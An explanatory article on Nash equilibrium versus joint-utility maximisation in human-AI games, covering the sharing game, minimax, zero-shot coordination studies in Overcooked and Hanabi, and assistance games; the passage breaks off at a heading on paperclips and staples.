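# Nash equilibrium and joint-utility maximisation in games between a human and an AI

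## What is the difference between a Nash equilibrium and a joint optimum?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A person and an AI system are often in such a situation, for example when they haggle over a price, divide up a job or share a road. What each should do then depends on what the other will do. The AI's developers have to decide what it should aim for. It could play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Or it could maximise a joint utility, a single number computed from both sides' results. A game with two choices for each side can show why these aims sometimes lead to the same behaviour and sometimes don't.

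Each participant in a game, or player, has a strategy, which is a full plan of action that may include choosing at random. A player's utility, or payoff, is a number that ranks outcomes for that player. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, the ordinal utilities 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as 7,326, 12.6 and minus a million. But players who choose at random have to compare gambles, which requires cardinal utility, where the sizes of the gaps between the numbers also matter. All payoffs below are cardinal.

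Neither concept requires the players to have human minds. Many economists follow Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour consistently tends to make more probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they like this definition because it lets game theory cover a bear, a bee, a firm or a country as well as a person. Under the same definition, the theory also covers an AI that reliably picks the actions that score highest on some objective.

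### The sharing game

Suppose a human and an AI each hold information that the other could use. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to share it or withhold it. Both start with 1. Sharing costs the sharer 1 and gives the other side 2. That produces four outcomes, with the human's payoff written first:

| | AI shares | AI withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Human shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
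| **Human withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff when the other player's strategy is fixed. If the AI shares, the human gets 2 by sharing and 3 by withholding. If the AI withholds, the human gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding. Withholding is therefore the human's best response either way, and since the game is symmetric, it is the AI's too. When both withhold, each gets 1 and neither can do better by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is the only one, even if the players can randomise, because if the AI shares with probability *q*, the human expects 2*q* from sharing and 1 + 2*q* from withholding, which is always 1 more.

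The simplest joint utility is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, which with equal weights is their total. Each act of sharing takes 1 from one side and adds 2 to the other, so it raises the total by 1. The total is 2 if neither side shares, 3 if one does and 4 if both do. The joint optimum is the pair of strategies that maximises the joint utility, which here is for both to share.

Game theorists call a game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) includes a harsher example, in which both players get 1 if they cooperate and −1 at the only equilibrium, while a player who cooperates alone gets −10 and the other gets 10. In all such games, both players prefer mutual cooperation to the equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the sharing game, mutual withholding is the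 only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient, and it is the one where two self-interested players end up.

Computer scientists use the price of anarchy to measure how much players lose by ending up at a Nash equilibrium instead of the joint optimum. It is the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the best achievable outcome. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, developed the measure for internet traffic, where users route their data selfishly and no authority steers them towards the social optimum. In their smallest case, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If both pick a link by coin toss, they are at a Nash equilibrium. Half the time they choose the same link, which then carries 2 units, and half the time each link carries 1, so the expected load on the busier link is 1.5. A coordinator would give each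 user a separate link, for a load of 1. The price of anarchy is therefore 3/2, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that with two identical links it is never higher, however many users there are.

Those are costs, so a higher ratio is worse. With payoffs, the equilibrium total is usually the numerator as well, so the ratio for the sharing game is 2/4, or one half. Adding 10 to every payoff in the table would change the ratio to 22/24, making the equilibrium look almost as good as the optimum, even though nobody would have a reason to act differently. Rescaling utilities in this way changes their sums and ratios but not the players' best responses.

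### A test that a pair passes, and a score that every pair has

It is tempting to read "both withhold" and "both share" as two competing solutions to the sharing game. They answer different questions. Write *u*_H and *u*_A for the payoffs of the human and the AI, and (*h*, *a*) for a pair of strategies. The pair is a Nash equilibrium if

*u*_H(*h*, *a*) ≥ *u*_H(*h*′, *a*) for every alternative *h*′ open to the human, and

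*u*_A(*h*, *a*) ≥ *u*_A(*h*, *a*′) for every alternative *a*′ open to the AI.

Nash equilibrium is a stability condition that a pair of strategies either meets or fails, whereas joint utility ranks all pairs by their total, stable or not. In the sharing game, mutual withholding is stable and has a total of 2, while mutual sharing is unstable and has a total of 4. A designer can also combine the two criteria by looking for the stable pair with the highest total. The ratio of that total to the best total of any pair is called the price of stability. The sharing game has only one equilibrium, and its price of stability is one half.

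Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium, provided players may randomise. He defined a rule that takes any combination of strategies and shifts each player's probabilities towards the choices that would have given that player a higher payoff. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a rule leaves at least one combination unchanged, and in any such combination no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This proves that an equilibrium exists, but not that it is good for any of the players.

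The two inequalities also require fewer assumptions than a sum does. Each compares two payoffs of the same player, so nobody needs to know whether 1 unit for the human is worth 1 unit for the AI. Adding up the players' payoffs assumes they are comparable, which Nash thought "unnecessarily restrictive" even when the players collaborate.

Whether two players can get from the stable outcome to the better one depends a good deal on whether they can make binding agreements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses this to distinguish non-cooperative game theory, which studies players whose choices nobody can enforce, from cooperative game theory, in which players can make such agreements before play. In Nash's version of the cooperative theory, players may talk and form coalitions that an umpire enforces. If the human and the AI promise each other to share but have no umpire,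 the promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table, and each still gains 1 by breaking it. An umpire would let them settle on 2 each, because neither could then withhold.

The names "cooperative" and "non-cooperative" mislead people because they describe whether agreements can be enforced, not whether the players get along. Two players with identical interests and no contract are in a non-cooperative game, even though machine-learning researchers would usually call it a cooperative one. Nash connected the two theories by proposing to write the negotiation into a larger non-cooperative game, with each step of the bargaining as a move, and then look for that game's equilibria.

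### Three classes of game

How far the equilibrium and the joint optimum can drift apart depends on how far the players' interests agree.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's equal loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. The first bridge is safe, the second carries a 10 per cent risk of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20 per cent risk from cobras. The fugitive gets 1 for escaping and the pursuer gets 1 if the fugitive dies from any cause, so the total is always 1. An AI built to maximise the unweighted sum would therefore have no reason to choose one bridge over another, or to prefer winning to losing.

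The equilibrium, by contrast, specifies how often each player should choose each bridge. The fugitive should take the safe bridge about 30 per cent of the time, the one with rocks 33 per cent and the one with cobras 37 per cent, so that the pursuer gains nothing by favouring any bridge. The pursuer should watch them about 40, 34 and 26 per cent of the time. The fugitive then escapes in roughly 60 per cent of cases, and uses the most dangerous bridge most often because the pursuer watches it least. If the players' utilities have unequal weights, the joint utility does depend on how they play, but maximising it is the same as playing for whoever has the larger weight.

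In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Every joint optimum of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching from a pair of strategies that already gives the highest common payoff.

The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the human and the AI each file their notes in one of two systems, a good one (High) and a poor one (Low), and the notes are useless unless both are in the same place:

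| | AI: High | AI: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Human: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players choosing Low is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to High alone drops from 1 to 0, but it is not the joint optimum. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses High with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3. The price of anarchy is therefore 1/3, while the price of stability is 1 because the best equilibrium is also the best outcome.

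In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) call this game Hi-Lo and argue that standard theory cannot explain why anyone picks High. A player has reason to choose High only if they expect the other to choose it, and the other is in the same position, so the reasoning is circular. Assuming that the other player is equally likely to choose either option doesn't solve the problem. High would then have an average payoff of 1 and Low a half, which favours High. But an equally clever partner would reason the same way and choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption. Yet in experiments that Gold and Colman cite, virtually everyone chooses High.

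Caring about the other player's payoff doesn't help in Hi-Lo. The two players' payoffs are always equal, so if each player maximises a weighted average of its own payoff and the other's, the payoffs and equilibria stay the same. Gold and Colman conclude that the players need to change the question they ask, as well as what they value. In what they call team reasoning, each player first asks which pair of strategies would be best for the two of them together, then plays its own part.

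This difference matters when building an AI because "maximise the joint utility" can mean two things. The AI might predict what the human will do and choose the action that maximises the total given that prediction. Or it might find the pair of actions with the highest total and take its own action from that pair. If the human has filed everything under Low for years, the first AI also files under Low, and both get 1. The second AI files under High, and both get 0.

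Most dealings between people and machines are general-sum games, in which interests may partly agree and partly conflict. In these games the equilibrium and the joint optimum can be completely different outcomes, as in the sharing game, but they can also coincide, as in the stag hunt, which goes back to a story by Rousseau. Gold and Colman give the payoffs as 9 each if both players hunt the stag and 7 each if both hunt hares. If they split up, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter 0. Both outcomes in which the players make the same choice are equilibria, and the one in which they hunt the stag is the joint optimum. A self-interested player should hunt the stag only if the other is at least 87.5 per cent likely to do the same. For a player maximising the total payoff, the threshold is 37.5 per cent, and below it even that player should hunt hares.

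### When only the AI maximises the sum

So far both players have had the same kind of aim, but a developer chooses only the AI's objective, not the human's. If an AI that maximises the unweighted sum plays the sharing game with a human who maximises their own payoff, the AI always shares, because sharing raises the total from 3 to 4 if the human shares and from 2 to 3 if the human withholds. The human then withholds, which gives them 3 instead of 2. The AI gets 0, so the total is 3.

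| Human maximises | AI maximises | Human's payoff | AI's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| own payoff | own payoff | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| own payoff | the sum | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| the sum | own payoff | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| the sum | the sum | 2 | 2 | 4 |

This unconditional generosity depends on the payoffs in the sharing game, and sum-maximisers don't show it in every game. In the stag hunt, a sum-maximiser who is sure that the other player will chase hares does better to chase hares too, because the total is then 14 instead of 8. Gold and Colman seem to be mistaken when they write that weighting both payoffs equally turns the prisoner's dilemma into a Hi-Lo game, in which mutual defection would remain an equilibrium. It would remain one only if a player who switched to cooperating alone did not raise the total. That switch raises the total from 2 to 5 with the payoffs they use, and from 2 to 3 in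 the sharing game, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium between two sum-maximisers in either case.

Whether it is a bad outcome for the human to get 3 and the AI 0 depends on what the 0 measures. On Samuelson's definition, an AI that consistently maximises the total has the total as its utility. Its utility here is therefore 3, the most it could get against this human, and the result is an equilibrium of the game defined by the players' actual utilities. The 0 in the table must then record something other than what the AI is trying to achieve, perhaps a software counter that matters to nobody. In that case, the human has the highest payoff anywhere in the table, more than they would get at the joint optimum, and the AI has done exactly what its user would want.

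But the 0 might also represent someone's loss. The AI may be acting for a second person, whose information it has given away without getting anything in return, or for a company that pays for the work. On some views, the AI may have interests of its own. In any of these cases, the outcome looks like exploitation, because the AI got 0 when it could have secured at least 1 by withholding, whatever the human did.

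Theorists of team reasoning disagree about the same case when both players are human. As Gold and Colman describe it, Michael Bacharach's theory allows a team reasoner to cooperate even with someone certain to defect, as long as the total payoff is higher than under mutual defection. The cooperator may get 0, because their aim is to raise the total. Robert Sugden finds this deeply worrying. In his version, each member must get more than they could guarantee themselves alone, and nobody cooperates without assurance that the others will too. A player in the sharing game can guarantee themselves 1, so Sugden's theory rules out the AI cooperating for 0, while Bacharach's allows it.

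If both payoffs count equally, there is a loss on either view, because the total is 3 and could have been 4. The AI can't raise the total to 4 by its own choice. Withholding would lower it to 2. Announcing its choice first, as the leader does in a Stackelberg equilibrium, would change nothing, because withholding is the human's best response to whatever the AI announces.

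## Why does equilibrium play work against a human opponent and often fail with a human partner?

An AI that plays its half of an equilibrium can't make the human play the other half. People get tired, misread the position and stick to habits. In a two-player zero-sum game, none of this can hurt the AI, and some of it helps. When the two have to work together, the same lapses can make both lose most of what they could have gained.

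### The minimax guarantee

Suppose (*h*₀, *a*₀) is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, and write *v* for the AI's payoff there. By definition, the human can't gain by switching from *h*₀ to another strategy *h* while the AI keeps to *a*₀. In a zero-sum game, a switch that gains the human nothing costs the AI nothing, so

*u*_A(*h*, *a*₀) ≥ *u*_A(*h*₀, *a*₀) = *v* for every strategy *h* open to the human.

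The AI averages at least *v* whether the human plays brilliantly, badly or at random, and even if the human knows *a*₀ in advance. By the same argument the human can hold the AI to *v* by playing *h*₀, so *v* is also the most that the AI can guarantee itself. Game theorists call *v* the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has one, provided the players may randomise. His minimax theorem states that

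max over *a* of min over *h* of *u*_A(*h*, *a*) = min over *h* of max over *a* of *u*_A(*h*, *a*) = *v*.

The left side is the AI's expected payoff when it must announce its strategy first, and so picks the one with the best worst case, while the right side is its expected payoff when the human must announce first. Because the two sides are equal, neither player loses by revealing how they will randomise, as long as the actual draw stays hidden. For example, the fugitive at the three bridges escapes about 60 per cent of the time by choosing a bridge at random with the equilibrium probabilities, wherever the pursuer waits.

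In these games, it also doesn't matter which equilibrium the AI chooses. All equilibria have the same value, and each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees that value whatever the other player does. If the AI takes its strategy from one equilibrium and the human takes theirs from another, the result is therefore still an equilibrium. In the filing game, by contrast, both players get 0 if one plays High from one equilibrium and the other plays Low from another.

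Despite its guarantee, an equilibrium strategy can fail to exploit a weak opponent, as rock-paper-scissors shows. If a win counts as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the value of the game is 0, and at the only equilibrium each player chooses each move a third of the time. If the human instead plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the equilibrium AI still averages 0, because every strategy does equally well against an opponent who chooses evenly at random. An AI that always played paper would win half the rounds and lose a quarter, for an average of 0.25. But exploiting a weak opponent requires the AI to take a risk that equilibrium play avoids. In this case, a human who noticed the pattern could switch to scissors and win every round.

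In chess or poker, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, many human mistakes lose ground even against an opponent who isn't looking for them, so an AI can win heavily without any model of the person it is playing. Self-play, which trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself, therefore suits these games well. If self-play converges, it finds a Nash equilibrium. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) credits self-play with superhuman play in chess, Go and poker.

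### Where the guarantee stops

With three players, equilibrium play can lose on average. Suppose three players each show heads or tails. If one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them 1, and if all three match, nobody pays. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium strategy for everyone, and each player averages 0. But if two players secretly agree to always show the same face, chosen at random, the third, still tossing a coin, is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. An equilibrium only rules out gains for a player who switches strategy alone, so it doesn't protect the third player against two who switch together. Most of the play in Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, consists of making and breaking such agreements.

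The guarantee also applies only to the exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for a game as large as Go. A trained program only approximates it, and can have weaknesses that play against its own copies never exposes. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by luring KataGo into misjudging a large ring of stones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the project, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a strong program without a computer's help. Members of the same group later tested three defences, which included training on the attack and replacing the type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against newly trained adversaries. These results don't contradict the theorem, since a true equilibrium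 strategy for Go would have no such weakness, but they show that an AI's record against its own copies is poor evidence that it has found one.

### The same mistake in two games

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to show why a partner's mistakes matter so much more than an opponent's. In both, the AI moves left or right, and then the human moves.

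In the competitive game, the human wants to minimise the AI's reward. The AI goes right because it gets at least 3 there, and would get less on the left if the human replied well. If the human then replies badly, the AI gets 7.

In the cooperative game, both players want a high reward. The AI goes left because the human's best reply there leads to a reward of 8. If the human replies badly, both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

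Both AIs plan for a human who replies perfectly. Against an opponent that is the most pessimistic assumption the AI could make, so any surprise is a pleasant one. With a partner it is the most optimistic. The algebra shows the same reversal. In a common-payoff game the AI's payoff is the human's payoff, so the condition that the human can't gain by switching now says

*u*_A(*h*, *a*₀) ≤ *u*_A(*h*₀, *a*₀) for every strategy *h* open to the human.

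In the zero-sum game, the AI's equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the human does. With a human partner, the equilibrium payoff is the most the AI can get from its strategy, and it gets that much only if the human plays their side of the equilibrium.

An AI could also plan for the worst with a partner. In the filing game, it would choose High a third of the time and Low otherwise, which secures an average of 2/3 whatever the human does. But this treats the partner as an opponent and gives up most of the 2 they could have had. Equilibrium play is safe in some other general-sum games. In the sharing game it yields a low payoff, but a human who departs from the equilibrium by sharing raises the withholding AI's payoff from 1 to 3.

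### A shared kitchen

To test whether people and trained agents run into this problem, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two chefs share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup served gives both players a reward of 20. At each time step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or interact with whatever is in front of them.

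The five kitchens pose different problems. In Cramped Room, the players keep getting in each other's way. Coordination Ring is a loop in which they need to agree on a direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, one player is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it.

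Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by self-play and others by population-based training, in which agents play with one another and mutated copies of the best ones replace the worst. None of these agents saw any human play. To train a human-aware agent, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, then trained a neural network on half of the recordings to imitate the players. The human-aware agent learned, by trial and error, to earn as much as possible alongside this imitation human.

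The researchers used the other half of the recordings to build a second model that imitated human play, which stood in for a new partner at test time. The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. They did far worse with the simulated human partner, and struggled to match an agent that only copied human moves. The human-aware agent did considerably better.

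Part of any drop in score comes from the partner's clumsiness, since no agent can score as much with a slow cook as with a fast one. The researchers separated this effect from bad coordination by training another agent directly with the simulated partner. This agent's score showed what was achievable with that partner, and the self-play agent scored well below that.

The comparison also included planning programs, in the two kitchens where the computation was feasible. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both players, carried out its own first step, watched what the partner did and then replanned, like the AI in the filing example that finds the best pair of actions and plays its part. It still did poorly, because each new plan assumed an ideal partner, who moved much faster than people do. A planner with an exact model of the simulated partner did well, but when given the slightly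 different model from the first half of the recordings, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. Predicting the human is better than assuming a perfect partner only if the prediction is good enough or the agent can cope with prediction errors.

In the human test, 60 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each played all five kitchens with only one type of agent. The human-aware agent scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The overall effect of agent type was significant (*F*(2, 224) = 6.49, *p* < 0.01), as was the human-aware agent's lead over each alternative. In some kitchens, the human-aware agent did better with people than people did with each other.

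The effect was weaker than in simulation. The *F* value implies that agent type accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in reward left after allowing for the kitchen and the player's position. The figure of 224 is much larger than the number of participants, so the test seems to have counted each person's games as separate observations, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

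Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always delivered its soup by the same route, even with someone standing in the way, and people learned to step aside. In Coordination Ring, it kept moving in one direction and colliding with people until they gave way. Some of the agent's score therefore came from people adapting to it. The simulated partner couldn't adapt, so it made self-play look worse than it was with real people.

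Training with the imitation human may have helped simply because it behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, which would prepare the agent for a wider range of situations whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because population-trained agents, which should be more robust, had the same trouble. They allowed that self-play across a wide enough variety of kitchens might recover most of the loss.

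### Private conventions

The self-play agents made soup very efficiently with each other, but they had trouble with strangers, largely because a common-payoff game can have many good equilibria. Whenever some options are interchangeable, swapping their labels turns one joint optimum into another.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten identical levers. Two players each pull one without communicating, and both get 1 if they pull the same lever and 0 otherwise. Matching on any of the ten is an equilibrium and a joint optimum. In self-play, a single training process controls both players, so it can settle on any lever at random. Two agents from separate training runs will therefore match only a tenth of the time. Players who use team reasoning ask what would be best for the pair, which solves the filing game but not this one, because ten pairs of choices are equally good. People often solve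 such problems by choosing an option that stands out, such as a famous place to look for a friend lost in New York, but none of the levers stands out.

The number of conventions grows quickly with the number of players. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) placed four agents in the middle of a small grid with four goals around them, one for each agent. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, and any of them works if all the agents use the same one. Teams trained together by self-play scored 990 points per episode. When Kang and colleagues mixed agents from separate training runs, a test called cross-play, the average fell to 77.

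In games more complex than choosing a lever, conventions resemble a private language. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on a limited supply of hints. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained by self-play averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners, but 2.52 when paired with independently trained agents (cross-play). In one pairing, an agent gave a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, and the partner took it as a signal to play its second. Each interpretation is part of a high-scoring equilibrium, but a new human partner would know neither.

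### Training for a stranger

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, does not need the recordings of people that the human-aware agent needed. Suppose that one of the ten levers gives a reward of only 0.9, while the other nine give 1. A self-play agent will avoid the 0.9 lever because the others give more. But two strangers cannot tell the nine better levers apart, so if each pulls one of them, they match one time in nine and get an average reward of about 0.11. Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that both strangers can single out.

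Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest payoff *J*(*π*₁, *π*₂). Other-Play instead maximises the average

E[*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))],

where *φ* is a relabelling, drawn at random from all those that leave the game unchanged. If an agent settles on the third lever, its relabelled partner may pull any of the nine that pay 1, and they rarely match. The 0.9 lever stays the same under every relabelling, so that is where the agent ends up. Hu and colleagues prove that if designers who cannot consult each other all use this rule, none of them gains by switching to another, and no other arrangement of this kind pays more.

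In Hanabi, shuffling the card colours separately for each player during training stopped colours from carrying secret meanings. This raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents that also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, shuffling raised it from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores barely changed.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each played one game with the Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, knowing nothing about either. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and ran out of lives in 45 per cent of games, while teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and ran out of lives in 85 per cent. In comparisons between games played with the same deck, the Other-Play agent did better in 15, tied in 2 and did worse in 3.

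That difference is large for such a small experiment, but the scores are low compared with the average of about 15 achieved by a program that other researchers wrote by hand in 2017 to play Hanabi with people. Other-Play also only removes conventions that depend on symmetries the designers have listed. One of the trained agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play their fifth card, a convention that shuffling the colours can't prevent. The proof also assumes that the partner follows the same rule, whereas people bring their own conventions.

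*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, which prepares an AI to work with varied partners. The researchers first train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents settle on different conventions. They keep three versions of each agent, from the start, midpoint and end of training, to get novices, average players and experts. A new agent then trains with partners from this pool. The partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

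Training with novices is essential. With a simulated human partner, the full method averaged 10.6 deliveries per episode, while a version trained only with experts averaged 4.7. With a partner that moved at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. Training only with experts is similar to planning with the cooperative game tree, which assumes that the AI's partner never makes a mistake.

Strouse and colleagues also ran a study with 114 people, each of whom played with agents from every training method. Fictitious Co-Play scored significantly higher than self-play, population training and training with an imitation human, and people strongly preferred it as a partner. The comparison with imitation is slightly weaker evidence because Strouse and colleagues built their imitation human from five recorded games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues had.

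### What the 2026 studies found with people

More recent methods try to make the training partners differ in useful ways. Kang and colleagues penalise a training partner for entering or approaching a particular state, which might mean standing on a certain square, so the partner has to find another way to make the soup. The AI then trains with many such partners, as well as with copies of itself. Over time, the procedure learns to avoid blocking anything essential, such as picking up a plate. In Counter Circuit, leaving out the penalised partners cut the cross-play score from 168 to 38.

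Kang and colleagues tested seven methods with 40 people, who each played 35 one-minute games without knowing which agent they had. State blocking had the highest scores in all five kitchens, the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for teamwork. The table compares six of the methods. MEP rewards a group of partners for behaving differently from each other, E3T mixes random moves into the partner's play, and GAMMA generates partners from a statistical model of recorded behaviour. The two score columns are averages calculated from the paper's results for each kitchen.

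| Training method | Score with a copy of itself | Score in cross-play | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 280 | 154 | 1.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 222 | 224 | 1.4 |
| MEP | 102 | 108 | 2.1 |
| E3T | 188 | 126 | 2.6 |
| GAMMA | 148 | 153 | 1.4 |
| State blocking | 306 | 279 | 2.9 |

With human partners, state blocking produced about 2.4 times as many deliveries as self-play. The comparison may have favoured state blocking, since Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each kitchen and ran the earlier methods from their official implementations.

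Cross-play is a poor guide to how the other methods fare with people. Fictitious Co-Play has the best cross-play score of the five but does hardly better than self-play with human partners, whereas E3T scores lower than self-play in cross-play but gets more than twice as many deliveries with people. The Hanabi experiment hinted at this, as its self-play agent averaged 20.99 with separately trained versions of itself but 9.15 with members of the board game club. An agent can evidently learn to play well with other programs trained in the same way without becoming easier for a person to work with. Because cross-play costs less than human studies, researchers often use it to decide which agents to test with people, and on these figures they may be discarding some good ones.

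Self-play's cross-play scores, which average 154, also differ widely between kitchens. In Forced Coordination, its score fell from 200 with a copy of itself to 10 with a separately trained agent. In Asymmetric Advantages, it fell only from 500 to 499, because a private convention does little harm where each player can do their own part of the job independently.

The modest result for Fictitious Co-Play contrasts with the clear win that Strouse and colleagues reported. Kang and colleagues used ten training runs for the method's pool of partners instead of 32, which may explain some of the difference.

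Carroll and colleagues (2019) left open the possibility that self-play would work if the agent saw enough different kitchens. Cross-environment cooperation (CEC) trains agents this way, and it copes with unfamiliar people and kitchens better than ordinary self-play does. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, compared CEC with their own method, which varies the partner as well as the kitchen. They used a simpler task in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. CEC handled new goal locations well but did worse when the partner was also new, scoring about half as much as their method, so varying the surroundings evidently doesn't remove private conventions by itself.

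Their method, CECP, first trains a group of agents by self-play across many generated kitchens, then trains a new agent with frozen versions of them at different levels of skill. The new agent also learns to predict what the game will look like one step ahead, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. Zhang and colleagues could read an estimate of the partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and found that the agent acted on this estimate. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent could add an onion to the nearest pot, which held one onion, or to a farther pot that held two. It usually chose the nearest pot with a skilled partner, but with a novice it tended to fill the farther one so that at least one soup would start cooking.

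In the human test, 73 people each played with six different agents in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. CECP earned significantly more than each of the other five in both kitchens, although it had trained in neither and four of its rivals had trained in the kitchen where they were tested. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. The experiment compares the remedies with one another but doesn't measure how much they improve on ordinary self-play, because no agent trained that way took part. The closest was CEC, which trained by self-play across many kitchens.

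Adding a second human makes it harder to cover all the ways a team might work. Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that a varied pool of training partners is then no longer enough, and that an agent trained to get by with everyone may be unable to sustain any good pattern of teamwork. During training, they reward agents for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully. The final agent then learns to steer the team towards the habits of higher-scoring teams. Their study with 30 people was, to their knowledge, the first to put two humans and one AI in the same *Overcooked* kitchen. They report better team performance than competing methods across their simulated and human tests.

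Much of this evidence comes from one game, *Overcooked*. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study coordination with unfamiliar partners, and almost all of them keep the kitchen fixed. Elsewhere, most benchmarks still test AI systems on their own, according to McDonald and Gonzalez (*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, 2026). The agents in these human studies were small networks trained for a single game, so the results don't settle whether a general-purpose assistant, which has learned from a great deal of human writing, would form private conventions to the same extent. The agents were also trained on the reward they shared with their human partners, such as 20 points for a soup, whereas an AI in an assistance game has to work out what the human wants.

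## What changes when the AI's payoff is the human's payoff?

Suppose the developers of the AI in the sharing game discard its payoffs and give it the human's instead. Each outcome then has a single number, which both players receive:

| | AI shares | AI withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Human shares** | 2 | 0 |
| **Human withholds** | 3 | 1 |

The AI's best response is now to share, whatever the human does, while the human's best response is still to withhold, whatever the AI does. The human therefore withholds, the AI shares, and both get a payoff of 3. This is the only Nash equilibrium and also the joint optimum.

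Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a general model on this idea, now usually called an assistance game. Its joint utility isn't a sum. It is the human's utility, counted once, and the AI has no payoff of its own to set against it. The players can't have a conflict of interest, so the only obstacle is that the AI doesn't know what the human's utility is. (With several humans who want different things, the problem of combining utilities returns.)

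An AI can share a human's payoff without sharing their tastes. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for that person, not to want coffee itself. Assistance games also differ from economic models of employment, in which employees have their own desires and employers have to design incentives around them. In an assistance game, the AI would do exactly the right thing if someone could write down the human's utility.

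### The parts of the game

An assistance game has eight components. The last column shows what each one is in the paperclip example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use.

| Component | Meaning | Paperclip example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world | The human's stock of paperclips and staples, and the round |
| *A*_H | The human's possible actions | Make 2 paperclips, 2 staples or one of each |
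| *A*_A | The AI's possible actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
| *T* | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | New items join the stock |
| Θ | The possible values of *θ*, which describes what the human wants | Every number from 0 to 1 |
| *R* | The reward that both players receive, given the state, their actions and *θ* | *θ* for each paperclip, 1 − *θ* for each staple |
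| *P*₀ | The probabilities of the starting states and of *θ* | No stock, and every *θ* equally likely |
| *γ* | A discount factor from 0 to 1, which sets how much later rewards count | 1, so both rounds count fully |

Before the first round, a starting state and a value of *θ* are drawn from the distribution *P*₀, which both players know. Only the human sees *θ*. In each round, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. Both players' policies can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also depend on *θ*. The joint optimum is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward.

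The human has a reason to teach and the AI has a reason to learn, although this definition requires neither, because their shared payoff is higher when the AI is better informed. In an earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues, the assistant also had to discover a hidden goal, but the model treated the human as part of the environment, so it couldn't represent the human's reasons to teach.

### Paperclips and staples

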